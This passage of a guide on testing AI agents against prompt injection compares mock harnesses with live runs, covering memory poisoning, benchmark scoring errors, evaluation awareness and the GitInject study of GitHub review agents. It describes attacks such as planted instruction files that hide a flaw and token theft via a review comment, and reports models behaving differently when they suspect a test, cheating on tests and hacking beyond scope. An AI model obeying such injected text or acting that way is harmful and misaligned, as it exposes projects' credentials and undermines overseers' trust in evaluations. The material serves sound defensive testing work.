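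Mocks make it easy to cover both places, since the tester only has to move a string from one field to another. The tester can just as easily put the string in file names, error messages and retrieved documents. A small trial can show where to concentrate. When Sakib and colleagues tried five pairs of tasks in both places and then used whichever place had looked worse, they got about 73% of the benefit of testing everything twice.

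### Memory and multi-step attacks

Testing some attacks requires a mock that keeps data between conversations. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets text into an agent's long-term memory, where it influences a later conversation. A test needs two conversations but no real services. In the first, a shop's agent reads a checkout note asking it to remember that one customer's refunds need no approval. The tester keeps the stored memory and starts a new conversation with an ordinary refund request for that customer. The control run repeats the second conversation with the false entry deleted.

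The tester should also inspect memory between sessions, because an agent may save injected text without acting on it. MINJA, an attack described in the survey by Li and colleagues, plants false memories through ordinary user queries. It got its text into memory 98.2% of the time but achieved its goal 76.8% of the time.

The memory software should be the deployed version, including the rules for what to save and the search that retrieves old entries. It can usually run on the tester's own machine. The store also needs a realistic amount of data. With only three entries, the search will almost always return the poisoned one, even if it would rank too low to be returned from a store of thousands. Poisoning can still work in large stores. In an attack on document search called PoisonedRAG, five planted texts produced the attacker's answer 91–99% of the time in databases with millions of entries.

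The same setup can test for a failure that needs no attacker. When a conversation grows too long, many harnesses replace the older parts with a summary, which may omit an instruction such as "ask before deleting anything". Li and colleagues found no benchmark for this failure. A tester could check for it by running the deployed summarizer on a long mock conversation and giving the agent a mock delete tool.

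A low success rate in a memory test may only mean that the attacks were weak. *AgentKillChain* (2026) ran 40 scenarios on 45 models and found unsafe behaviour in 1.39% of the 1,800 runs, mostly in single-phase scenarios. In the AgentLAB benchmark, which has 28 simulated environments, long attacks succeeded about 70% of the time against GPT-5.1. The two benchmarks differ in their models, attacks and scoring, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these. Still, a tester who saw only the lower figure would be misled.

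Attacks with several steps also need state, even within one conversation. To steal the address in order 4418, the agent has to look up the order and then send what it found, so the mock must return the right record for the order number the agent passes. In Agent Security Bench, a widely used set of injection tests, the prepared answers don't depend on the values in the call. Bhagwatkar and colleagues point out that an agent can get a perfect score for usefulness on this benchmark by calling every available tool, in any order.

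### How mock tests go wrong

**The attack overwrites information that the task needs.** In some AgentDojo cases, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injected text has replaced the items and amounts on it, so the agent can't complete the task even if it ignores the attack. Other cases fail an agent for harmless extra actions. In one, the agent must send a summary to a colleague, and it fails if it sends the right summary and a second message, because the check requires exactly one new message in the colleague's inbox. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected such cases, the share of user tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. NIST has also fixed bugs and removed low-quality tasks in its own version of AgentDojo. Testers writing new cases should add the attack to the existing text without removing the original information.

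Agent Security Bench counts an attack as successful when the agent calls the attacker's tool, but it adds that tool to the agent's selection even when the agent didn't choose it. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose from all the tools, including the attacker's, the success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.25%, so most of the original successes were false positives.

**The agent never reads the attack.** The harness may cut off the injected text, or the agent may answer without opening the poisoned record, and the log then looks the same as if the model had resisted. The tester should save the model's complete input and search it for the injected text, which some interception tools do automatically, then report the attack's success rate among the runs where the text reached the model. This matters especially when comparing attacks placed in a tool's description with attacks placed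 in its output, because the model normally receives the description at the start but receives the output only if the agent calls the tool.

**The agent is too weak to carry out the attack.** In the AgentDojo tests by Sakib and colleagues, attacks in tool outputs succeeded about 17% of the time against Ministral 3B and 62% against the much larger Mistral Large. The small model probably resists more attacks because it can't complete many of the attacker's tasks, not because it is better at recognizing attacks. To check this, testers can give the agent the attacker's task as a user request. If it can't look up an order and email the address when the user asks, its failure to do so under attack is not evidence of security.

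Li and colleagues ran 12 models on AgentDojo and reported an attack success rate of 100% for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok 4.20 appeared to be the safest at 40%. These figures look inverted. Sakib and colleagues measured 0% for GPT-5.4 in 403 AgentDojo runs with the attack in tool outputs, and Li and colleagues themselves measured 0% on InjecAgent for all three models with 100% rates on AgentDojo.

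The likely cause is confusion over what AgentDojo's "security" score means. Li and colleagues calculated the attack success rate as one minus this score, which is correct if a high score means the agent resisted. But Invariant Labs, an AI security company, says the score measures whether an attacker can achieve their goal. If a high score means the attack worked, the subtraction reverses the result. The documentation for the UK version of AgentDojo is ambiguous, because it defines security as avoiding the attacker's goal and then labels it the attack success rate.

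Some evidence points against an inversion. Llama 4 Maverick was by far the most vulnerable model on InjecAgent, at 42%, but reversing its AgentDojo score would give it a rate of only 8% there. Li and colleagues also suggest that the 100% rates occur because highly capable models follow every instruction they read, including injected ones. Only the scoring code or the original logs could show whether the scores were inverted.

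The direction of the AgentDojo column affects the paper's main finding, that four safety benchmarks rank models no more consistently than chance. The paper measures agreement with a coefficient that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and reports 0.10. Recalculating from the rounded scores in its table gives about 0.2, and reversing the AgentDojo column raises this to about 0.56. Until someone checks the direction, the column is not good evidence about which models resist injection.

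Testers can catch this error before they run a real model by writing two scripted agents, one that always obeys the injected text and one that always ignores it, and running both through the scoring code. The first should get an attack success rate of 100% and the second 0%.

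## Whether the agent recognizes the test

A mock can show how often a model follows an injected note only if the model treats the note as it would in the deployed shop. But if the customer's name is Test User and the database holds only two orders, the model may infer that it is in a test and handle the note more cautiously than usual. The attack would then fail in the mock but work on the deployed agent, so the mock would misrepresent the model's behavior, which it was supposed to test faithfully.

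Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. It distorts a result only if the model also suspects a test without any mention of one, and then acts differently. Studies rarely measure the ability, the suspicion and the change in behavior together.

### The WARP study

In *WARP*, Li, Chew and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on prompt injection. They studied 4,608 runs by six leading models on AgentDojo, InjecAgent, WASP and DoomArena, a framework for adding attacks to existing agent environments. When asked what each run was for, the models classified more than half of the runs on every benchmark as evaluations. On three of the four benchmarks, models also mentioned unprompted that they might be in an evaluation.

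"More than half" is hard to interpret on its own because models also mistake real use for tests. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real programming sessions as evaluations.

The WARP experiment on behaviour is more informative. Adding an explicit cue that the agent was in an evaluation lowered the attack success rate on DoomArena by 10.9 percentage points. A cue of the same length without that meaning did not lower it, so the extra text alone can't explain the drop. If the starting point was the six models' ordinary rate of 22.3%, the cue cut successful attacks roughly in half.

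This doesn't mean that DoomArena understates the danger by 10.9 points. The size of the error depends on how often the agents already suspected a test without the cue. Let s be the share of runs in which they did, and assume that suspicion has the same effect as the cue. The ordinary rate then combines suspicious runs, where attacks succeed 11.4% of the time, with unsuspicious runs, where they succeed at some higher rate r:

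22.3% = s × 11.4% + (1 − s) × r

The benchmark's 22.3% attack success rate is accurate if the agent never suspects a test. If the agent suspects one in 20% of runs, the success rate against an unsuspecting agent is 25%. If it suspects one in half of runs, that rate is 33%, and the benchmark misses a third of the attacks that would work on an unsuspecting agent. Asking the models directly whether they suspect a test doesn't reveal how often they do, because the question itself raises the suspicion.

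Li, Chew and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, and it separated attacked runs from safe ones by about two standard deviations. This is weaker evidence about whether the model recognizes the test, since an attack might affect the activations in the same way during real use.

They then built a benchmark of 50 browser tasks. Models recognized it as a test less often than a version made without the rewriting step. Attacks succeeded 80.7% of the time on the new benchmark, compared with 22.3% on DoomArena and 27.0% on WASP. Realism can't be credited with the whole increase, because they also designed the new tasks to be more challenging.

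### How suspicion affects behaviour

The size of the effect, and even its direction, varies across other experiments. Most test whether an agent misbehaves on its own initiative, not whether it obeys an attacker, so they are only indirectly relevant to injection tests.

In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it, the same direction of effect as in WARP. But a model that recognizes a test may also take more risks, because nothing real seems to be at stake. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), an agent that had concluded its task was artificial then tried hacks outside its permitted scope.

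There are null results too. *Trilemma* (2026) examined 140 agents, all running on open-weight models, in situations where honesty could conflict with keeping a secret. Deception was about as common among agents that voiced suspicion of a test as among the rest. This comparison is correlational, since the researchers didn't control which agents became suspicious.

Several other studies use Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents a scenario and plays both the user and the tools for the model under test. Kissane and colleagues gave this simulator real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The realism win rate, which is how often a judge mistook the test for a real session, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. A judge that couldn't tell the two apart would be wrong 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model under test, had to fix a program without changing its tests, one of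 which was impossible to pass. It cheated at about the same rate in the realistic and unrealistic versions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its changes to the tool reduced voiced awareness of being tested by a median of 47% on Claude models, but most models misbehaved about as often as before.

Making a test more realistic can also affect different models in opposite ways. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the simulator revise each message and tool reply until it looked more like real use. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had mostly misbehaved by taking drastic steps in blunt, high-pressure scenarios, which the revisions replaced with subtler ones. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along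 with harm hidden in routine work. Revising a test for realism can therefore change which behaviours it measures, as well as whether the model thinks it is being tested.

Given this variation, the effect has to be measured on the agent being tested, rather than corrected for by adding 10.9 points to a mock's result.

### What gives a test away

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separate clues in the environment from clues in the task. They copied the system prompt and tools of Claude Code, a programming agent, and had a language model simulate ordinary jobs from their institute's own use of it. The best tested model picked out the simulated session only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the job offered a chance to sabotage safety research, all the models found the simulation easier to spot, although the environment was just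 as good.

Clues in the environment are mostly a matter of data, and repairing them doesn't require real services. Souly and colleagues mention suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake tool replies. Kissane and colleagues found that judges often rejected a session as "too clean", or because the user behaved unrealistically or applied artificial pressure. For the shop's agent, the clues and their repairs might look like this:

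| Clue | In the shop test | Cheap repair |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder names | Test User, 1 Example Street | Specific, varied names and addresses |
| Empty surroundings | Two orders and an empty mailbox | Hundreds of generated orders and old emails |
| Data that is too clean | Every checkout note is one tidy sentence | Typing errors, cancelled orders, pointless notes |
| Implausible coincidence | The only note in the database is the attack | Ordinary notes on many other orders |
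| Convenient tools | A tool for exporting every customer's address | The deployed agent's own tool list |
| Contradictory replies | The email has "gone" but isn't in the sent folder | A mock with state |

The canary needs the same care. An ordinary street name doesn't advertise its purpose, while a random string of letters might.

Using the company's existing harness is another easy way to make tests more realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran models inside real programming harnesses while still simulating the content. On programming tasks, this raised the realism win rate from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the other four models still mistook the test for real use no more than 3% of the time. Recent models also recognized simulations of ordinary work. When the simulator started from the first message of a real session, the win rate stayed below 20% for both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8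 with either repair alone. Souly and colleagues' near-chance results may no longer hold, since they came from 2025 models and a different comparison.

Testers can avoid inventing most of the data by starting from a recorded session. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe two methods that do this. LURE replays real agent sessions and adds the test request at the end. OpenAI has a candidate model continue anonymized conversations from its own service, and the model then says it is being tested about as often as it does in ordinary traffic. An injection tester could replay a real support conversation up to the order look-up and insert the attack into the returned record. The recording contains customers' data, so the tester should first replace names and addresses, using the same replacement each time a name appears.

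Clues in the task are harder to remove. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* found that more natural user messages did little to make whole scenarios more realistic, because the story's structure and harmful subject still suggested a test. In a scenario where the agent could prevent its own shutdown, Kissane and colleagues got a realism win rate near 0% even with real prompts and code. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15%, and adding the real material to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

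But testers can sometimes leave an obvious attack as it is. If a real fraudster would write the same clumsy note, the deployed agent would see the same clue and could become just as suspicious. Souly and colleagues argue that, for tasks in general, a clue doesn't bias the test if it is equally common in real use. Testers should remove whatever only a test would contain and leave the attacker's text as a real attacker would write it.

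Making a test more realistic can also hide the attack. In Petri 2.0, Anthropic moved opportunities for misbehaviour to later points and surrounded them with mundane content, and some models then missed those opportunities. After filling the shop's database, the tester should check that the poisoned note still reaches the model.

### A check testers can run

The check measures whether a model can recognize the test and whether its belief about being tested affects the result.

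1. **Collect real sessions.** Kissane and colleagues used sets of 25 to 30. The sessions should come from the same model and harness as the test and cover similar tasks.
2. **Compare them in pairs.** Show a judge model one test session and one real session in random order, and ask which is more realistic. The tested model should be one of the judges, since its own ability to spot the test is what matters.
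3. **Repeat with the control runs.** These contain no attack. If the judge recognizes them too, the environment is giving the test away. The judge's reasons show what to repair.
4. **Run the attack with and without a cue.** Use the same cases in at least three versions: unchanged, with a sentence stating that this is an evaluation, and with a neutral sentence of equal length. Compare the attack success rates.

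The choice of real sessions can bias the first part. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had six models judge real sessions produced by one another, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most like real use. If the real sessions come from one model and the test sessions from another, the judge may be responding to differences in writing style. Attacks cause a similar problem because ordinary sessions rarely contain them. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) included 10 sessions with misbehaviour among its 30 real ones so that misbehaviour alone wouldn't identify a session as a test.

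The wording of the question matters even more. On two benchmarks in EvalDetectBench, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 5% of sessions as tests when asked about the motive behind them, and more than 89% when asked about their origin. Testers should try several wordings and use those that best separate known tests from known real sessions. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues chose questions this way for each of 12 models. They found that a random test session scored as more test-like than a random real one 76–89% of the time.

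For the second part, a tester needs about 180 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 22.3% to 11.4%.

If a fourth version told the agent that the situation is real, the result would be hard to interpret. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open-weight models harmful requests in a chat, without tools. The models complied 18.0% of the time on average, compared with 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Both statements may simply make the request seem more serious, so a drop in compliance after a model is told about the grader doesn't prove that it behaves well only when watched.

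The absence of a drop doesn't prove that awareness is harmless either, because the agent may already have suspected a test in every run and learned nothing new from the cue. Counting the runs in which it voices suspicion gives a lower bound on s, the share in the equation above. Ahlqvist and colleagues regard the answers to a direct question as closer to an upper bound. The two bounds can be far apart, and the second assumes that the judge answers honestly. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues note that nobody has tested this assumption.

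A test that fools the judge may still be recognizable to the model. Nayan and colleagues rewrote prompts until models' answers were worse than chance at distinguishing tests from real use, but probes of the models' internal activations still separated the two almost perfectly. This doesn't show that models act on the signal, and a company that rents a closed model can't inspect its activations.

If the agent still often says it suspects a test after the easy repairs, a low attack success rate is inconclusive, and the tester should report it that way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model for this reason.

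## Credentials, sandboxes and network rules

More realistic names and fuller mailboxes can make a mock more convincing to the model, but they don't help test attacks that depend on the agent's runtime, meaning the machine that runs its commands and the platform settings that control that machine. An injected instruction to steal a password works only if the machine holds a password, the agent's commands can reach it, and there is a way to send it out. A mock rarely includes these details because its author would have to know about them in advance.

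Most of the evidence comes from GitHub. Projects there use workflows, files that list jobs for GitHub to run and the events that start them. Each job runs on a temporary machine called a runner. In many projects, one job runs an agent that reviews pull requests (proposed changes to the code). Anyone can open a pull request on a public project, so the agent reads text from strangers while holding the project's credentials.

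### What the mock leaves out

Four facts about the runtime often determine whether an attack works:

| Fact | On a GitHub runner | In a typical mock |
|---|---|---|
| Where the platform stores credentials | The step that downloads the code can save an access token on disk | There is no token |
| Which variables the sandbox hides | The agent's commands may not see the token among their settings | There is no sandbox |
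| Which connections the network blocks | The runner may refuse to send data to outside servers | Every upload succeeds |
| Which events start the job | The answer can depend on who opened the pull request | The tester starts the agent directly |

Leaving out the stored credential causes false negatives, while leaving out the other three mostly causes false positives.

These facts also change between versions. Older versions of GitHub's download step saved the token in the project's configuration file, while version 6 saves it in a separate temporary file. A mock that copies the old layout therefore puts the token in the wrong place for a project that has updated to version 6.

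A credential's permissions matter as much as its location. Levi's *GitLost* describes an attack in which a stranger's post on a public project led GitHub's agent to reveal data from the same organization's private projects. The agent's credential could read all of them. GitHub's default token covers only the project where the job runs, so with that token the same injection could not have reached the private projects. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes how a similar post led to editing rights over a Google Cloud project, through a leaked credentials file and a faulty list of permitted tools. Both attacks needed the model to obey the post, but the settings determined how much damage it could do.

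### How GitInject tests a workflow

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to get these facts from GitHub itself. It runs the real workflow in a temporary repository, then checks what changed there, such as whether a comment now contains the token.

An injection can't manipulate a fixed script that reads the result from the repository, but the script can't detect attacks that leave no trace there, such as persuading a reviewer to overlook a flaw. For those attacks, a language model judged the review, and the researchers manually checked every judgement they reported.

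They tested eleven attacks on workflows built around Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Cline, an open-source coding agent. Of the 23 pairings of attack and workflow they tried on GitHub, 15 succeeded with at least one model. They ran each test five times and got the same outcome every time, but an attack that fails all five times could still have a true success rate as high as 43%.

The most serious weakness is that a stranger can write instructions for the agent that reviews their pull request. Coding agents treat a project file such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md as instructions from the project's owners. When a workflow downloads a pull request for review, it also downloads any such file that the pull request adds. In one test, the pull request added a security module with a deliberate flaw, along with an instruction file that told the reviewer not to comment on that kind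 of code. Claude reported no security problem when the file was present, but reported the flaw when the file was removed.

Seven of the nine models obeyed attacks placed in instruction files. For those seven, the researchers also put the same text in the pull request's description. In 10 of 14 comparisons, the attack worked in the file but not in the description. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both.

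Although these were live runs, a tester could reproduce the faulty review in a container. The result depends on the model and on the harness that loads the file, and neither needs GitHub. A mock that gives the model a prepared pull request would miss the attack because it skips loading the file. The instruction-file attacks also succeeded in all five runs on both GitLab and Hugging Face, which suggests that they don't depend on anything specific to GitHub.

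The success of attacks in the description depended more on the platform. With Claude Code as the agent, a description containing a request for the token failed in all five runs on GitHub and GitLab but succeeded in all five on Hugging Face. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that the Hugging Face workflow doesn't separate the description from the owners' instructions, but they did not inspect the agent to confirm this.

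### A theft that only the real machine revealed

The saved token is the clearest example of a weakness that a mock would miss. The sandbox and network rules blocked three simpler attempts to steal it. The attack that worked had the agent read the copy on disk and include the token in its review. Posting reviews is the agent's job, so the network rules have to allow it.

Isbarov and colleagues then changed the workflows' settings and repeated nine of the attacks with the same models. They also ran five ordinary reviews under each configuration, to see what the defences cost:

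| Configuration | Attacks that worked (of 9) | Ordinary reviews completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9 | 5 |
| Token not saved on disk | 6 | 5 |
| Agent's commands restricted | 5 | 4 |
| Both, with Markdown files removed from the download | 2 | 4 |
| All of these, with strangers' pull requests excluded | 0 | 3 |

Not saving the token is a one-line change that stopped three thefts without affecting ordinary reviews. The models and attacks stayed the same, so this is direct evidence that a runtime setting can determine whether an attack succeeds. The change didn't stop the theft of Google's Gemini key, which the agent's own program holds in memory. Restricting commands didn't stop attacks on the reviewer's judgement, which need no commands. A tester therefore has to model each credential separately, and a mock with one fake token in one place covers only one of these thefts.

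### An attack that never started

Isbarov and colleagues nearly made the opposite error in their own results. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suggest attacks on a workflow that repairs failed tests. It proposed a pull request containing a failing test whose error message includes instructions for the agent. The failure starts a second job, in which Claude reads the log and repairs the code. The instructions tell Claude to move a release tag, the label that other projects use to fetch a particular version. Anyone who then requests version 1.0.0 gets code that nobody has reviewed.

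The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but the repair job never started when the attack came from an outsider's account. The workflow starts that job only if the event data names a pull request. GitHub leaves that field empty when the change comes from an outsider's copy of the project, so neither the quality of the attack nor the model's behaviour affected the outsider result.

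Someone building a mock would have no reason to include this rule, so a test on the mock would have shown a serious vulnerability. The live test also gave the wrong answer until the researchers ran it from an account with only the attacker's rights, so using the real platform isn't enough if the tester has more rights than the attacker would. Someone who can already push changes to the project could still carry out the attack, but the researchers dropped the finding because their study concerned outsiders.

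### Three simulators on the same attacks

To measure how often mocks make these errors, Isbarov and colleagues wrote ten attack tasks and rebuilt them in AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. With five models and two jobs for the agent, this gave 100 combinations. Of these, 69 could run in all three simulators and had a matching live result. They call these combinations attack channels, and 14 of the 69 worked live.

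| Simulator | Worked live: detected | Worked live: missed | Failed live: flagged | Failed live: passed as safe | Agreement with live result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 10 | 8 | 47 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 14 | 0 | 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 14 | 0 | 55 | 79.7% |

AgentDojo missed 71.4% of the working attacks and flagged 14.5% of those that failed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed every working attack and flagged nothing.

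The two simulators that detected nothing agreed with the live results more often than AgentDojo did. Most attacks failed live, so a test that labels every attack safe is right 55 times out of 69 (79.7%). AgentDojo detected four working attacks but raised eight false alarms, so it was right 51 times. Agreement is therefore a poor measure when most attacks fail. Averaging the share of working attacks detected and the share of failed attacks passed as safe gives 57% for AgentDojo and 50% for the other two, the same score as a test that ignores the attack.

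### What a "safe" result is worth

A tester who sees a "safe" result wants to know the probability that the attack would still work on the real system. Before any mock test, the best estimate for an attack from this set is the base rate:

14 / 69 = 20.3%

AgentDojo passed 57 attacks as safe, and 10 of them worked live:

10 / (10 + 47) = 17.5%

The "safe" result lowers the estimated risk by less than three percentage points. For InjecAgent and ToolEmu it doesn't lower the risk at all, because they gave the same answer for every attack. An alarm from AgentDojo raises the estimate to 33%, because 4 of its 12 alarms were correct.

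Even AgentDojo's small advantage may be luck. It flagged 29% of the attacks that worked and 15% of those that failed, but so few attacks worked that a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time (Fisher's exact test).

The same calculation works for other base rates. In terms of odds, which are the probability that an attack works divided by the probability that it fails:

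odds after a "safe" result = odds before × miss rate / (1 − false-positive rate)

For AgentDojo, the multiplier is 0.714 / 0.855, or about 0.84. If half of all attacks worked, a "safe" result would lower the estimated risk from 50% to 45.5%. If only 5% worked, it would lower the risk to 4.2%. A "safe" result from a mock that missed only 10% of working attacks, with AgentDojo's false-positive rate, would lower the original 20.3% to 2.9%. A mock's "safe" result therefore tells us little unless the mock contains the component that determines whether the attack works.

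Running the mock more often doesn't help. Each attack gave the same result in all five of its runs in each simulator, because a file missing from the mock is missing in every run. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), which sets out what different test environments can support, argues that an agent's high success with sandboxed tools is no evidence that the permission checks on a real account would contain it, however many scenarios are tested.

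A tester can use the log to decide which "safe" results to trust. If the model never tried to read the token, the result is evidence about the model. If it issued a command that should have read the token but the mock returned nothing, the tester should record the result as inconclusive. Isbarov and colleagues attribute the misses to this second case. Counting attempts would have caught the cases in which the model obeyed the attack, but would also have produced more false positives from attacks that the sandbox or network would have stopped.

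### Limits of the comparison

The 71.4% is high partly because the researchers chose most of the tasks to expose what a mock misses, so it doesn't estimate how many attacks AgentDojo misses in general. Six of the ten tasks depend on things that exist only on a real runner, and the sandbox or network blocks two more. The other two are controls that a mock can represent fully. An agent that answers customers and can't run commands is open to fewer attacks of this kind, so a mock of that agent should miss fewer.

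The 69 channels are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from ten tasks repeated across models and jobs. Isbarov and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 45–88% for AgentDojo's miss rate, but the interval would be wider if it accounted for the repetition.

The paper describes the false-positive rate as the share of infrastructure-blocked attacks that a simulator flags, but infrastructure can't have blocked all 55 attacks that failed live. The two blocked tasks, each run with five models and two jobs, account for at most 20 of them, so at least 35 failed for some other reason, such as a model refusing. Each simulator also used its own style of injection, so differences in wording may explain some of the disagreement. The setup matters too. Mock and live results should agree on the two controls, but for one of them, the release-tag attack, this holds only when the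 run comes from the owner's account and not from an outsider's.

Isbarov and colleagues say that these simulators were not designed to imitate GitHub's runners, and that adding the runner's state would narrow the gap. A tester can easily make some of these changes, such as placing a canary token where the real step saves a token, removing the variables that the sandbox hides, and making the mock refuse outside connections. The mock will then produce the right results for these attacks, but only because a live run showed what to add, and the next version of the platform may differ again.

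The live results apply only to projects that automatically run the agent on strangers' pull requests. GitHub can require an owner to approve each outsider's job before it starts, which prevents all of these attacks if the owner refuses. A company that uses this setting needs to test how carefully its staff approve jobs as well as how its agent behaves.

### Live disclosures and controlled simulations

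Researchers disagree about what security tests of agents should produce. Isbarov and colleagues present GitInject as a way to reproduce individual attacks, not as an exhaustive benchmark. They reported the working attacks to GitHub and the AI companies before releasing them. The argument for reproducing individual attacks is that a vulnerability depends on the particular configuration. A project's owners can't tell from a benchmark's attack success rate whether a stranger can steal their token. They need to know the exact model, harness and versions, who can start the job, which credential the agent holds, what the sandbox and network allow, and what the attack did. Failed attempts are also useful because they show which defences worked.

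The same objection applies to studies that analyse workflow files without running them. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that traces strangers' text through a workflow to an agent, or through the agent's output to later commands. The program flagged 519 possible vulnerabilities in 13,392 workflows, and the researchers judged 496 of these vulnerabilities exploitable under their threat model. They also examined 1,033 ready-made workflow components in GitHub's category for AI assistance. Only 21 had an explicit setting for who may use them.

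This method can cover thousands of projects, which live testing can't, and it is good at finding places where an attack could enter. But a workflow file doesn't show whether the model would follow an attacker's instructions, and it may not show what the sandbox or network would block. Replies from the projects offer some support for the findings. Wang and colleagues reported 187 previously unknown cases, received 26 responses, and saw 24 cases accepted or fixed. Most reports got no response, though, and a maintainer may fix a weakness without checking that anyone could exploit it. Attacking copies of a random sample of the 496 workflows in temporary repositories would give a much better estimate of how many are exploitable.

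Simulation is well suited to comparing models. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), a study of harmful requests passed from one agent to another, gave six models the same simulated tools, each of which returned a plausible success message. Differences in behaviour therefore had to come from the agents, and no real email or network traffic left the test. The study measured willingness to act, so the actions didn't need to succeed. GitInject can't make this comparison because it mostly ran each company's models in that company's own workflow. If Claude resists an attack that works on Gemini, the cause could be the model, the permitted commands or the way the workflow saves its token.

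Real services also make experiments harder to repeat. *DynSTEER* (2026), a method for evaluating agents while they work, used local simulated tools for its main experiment, because outside services go down, limit requests and change the format of their data. Its second experiment used real software projects in containers, and only 39 of the 100 sampled tasks remained after the researchers removed those whose containers would not load. Removing tasks this way can bias the result if they differ from the rest.

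Isbarov and colleagues limit their claim to the three simulators they tested and don't reject simulation in general. GitInject itself has an offline mode, which reconstructs the text the workflow would give the model and sends it directly. This tests only the model. The researchers used it to refine an attack before confirming it with a live run, which also tests the machine and the platform.

A container with real tools is a middle option. AgentCanary, a framework by Li and colleagues, gives agents working tools, inboxes and web pages in an isolated environment where changes persist between steps. If configured with the deployed settings, it could reproduce a stored credential or a hidden variable, but not the GitHub rule that stopped the release-tag attack.

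The two camps are mostly answering different questions. Simulation is better for comparing how likely two models are to follow injected instructions, because everything else can stay the same. Showing that a particular product is vulnerable requires a live run from the attacker's position, or at least a test that includes every component that could stop the attack.

### Whether realism raises unsafe rates

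The main comparison in Li and colleagues' survey of benchmarks, 50–86% in OpenAgentSafety against 23.9% in ToolEmu, doesn't isolate the effect of fidelity, because the tasks and models differ. The survey comes close to claiming that more realistic tests always find more unsafe behaviour, which would let testers treat a mock's result as a lower bound, but this comparison can't establish that. The gap may also have other explanations.

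One is the choice of which runs to count. OpenAgentSafety left out runs in which the agent never reached the dangerous part. Across all types of task, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unsafely in 49% of the runs that counted. But 40% of its runs never got that far, so it behaved unsafely in about 30% of all runs. The same calculation gives 30–41% for the seven models tested, which is much closer to ToolEmu's figure.

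The scoring method matters at least as much. In two comparisons that kept the environment the same, changing the scoring method doubled the measured rate of unsafe behaviour. A language-model judge found unsafe behaviour in 66% of the GPT-4o runs that counted, while scripts that inspected the environment's final state found it in 33%. In a sample of 100 GPT-4o runs, human reviewers labelled 72% unsafe, while the judge labelled 36% unsafe.

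Other benchmarks in the survey don't fit the pattern. WASP is the only one the survey classifies as live, yet attackers achieved their goals in at most 17% of cases, less than ToolEmu's 23.9%. Agent-SafetyBench, which the survey describes as 349 interactive environments, reports an average safety score of only 30.4%, although its environments are less realistic than OpenAgentSafety's.

Li and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that agents can seem safe because they aren't capable enough to do harm. That is true, but limited capability should lower unsafe rates most in realistic environments, where agents have to deal with logins and complicated web pages. The example they cite comes from WASP, which is at the realistic end of their scale. As agents improve, this effect should shrink, and unsafe rates in realistic tests may rise for that reason alone.

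Studies that keep the tasks and models the same give better evidence. In the GitInject comparison, 14 of the 69 attacks worked live and AgentDojo flagged 12, but the results differed for 18 attacks. For this set, realism changed which attacks worked much more than how many worked, although a different mix of tasks would have changed the balance.

*RT-Safe* (2026) isolates one aspect of realism and finds a consistent effect. It tests agents that move among pedestrians in a simulated world, using the same 288 pairs of models and tasks in two modes. In one mode, the world pauses while the model decides what to do, and in the other it keeps moving. Active collisions rose from 3.31 to 6.38 per episode when the world kept moving, and collisions increased for all eight models, even though the agents took shorter steps. The prompts also described the timing differently in each mode, so the world's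 movement wasn't the only difference, but the comparison is still far better controlled than one between unrelated benchmarks. The study concerns reaction time in a physical setting, so it provides little evidence about stolen tokens.

Yu and colleagues used a similar design to compare models with and without a working money-transfer tool, keeping the prompts and rules the same. Testers can do the same with their own agents by replacing one mock component at a time with a realistic one, then repeating the same attacks with the same model and scoring rule. If adding a canary token to the mock's disk turns several "safe" results into thefts, the earlier tests missed those thefts because there was no token to steal. If the results don't change, the tester can keep the mock component for those attacks and try replacing the next one.

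## Authorization logic

A canary token on a mock's disk can show that an agent would steal a credential, but not what the credential would let an attacker do. That depends on authorization, the checks that determine whether the principal behind a request may perform a given action on a given object.

### Exposing a tool and authorizing a call

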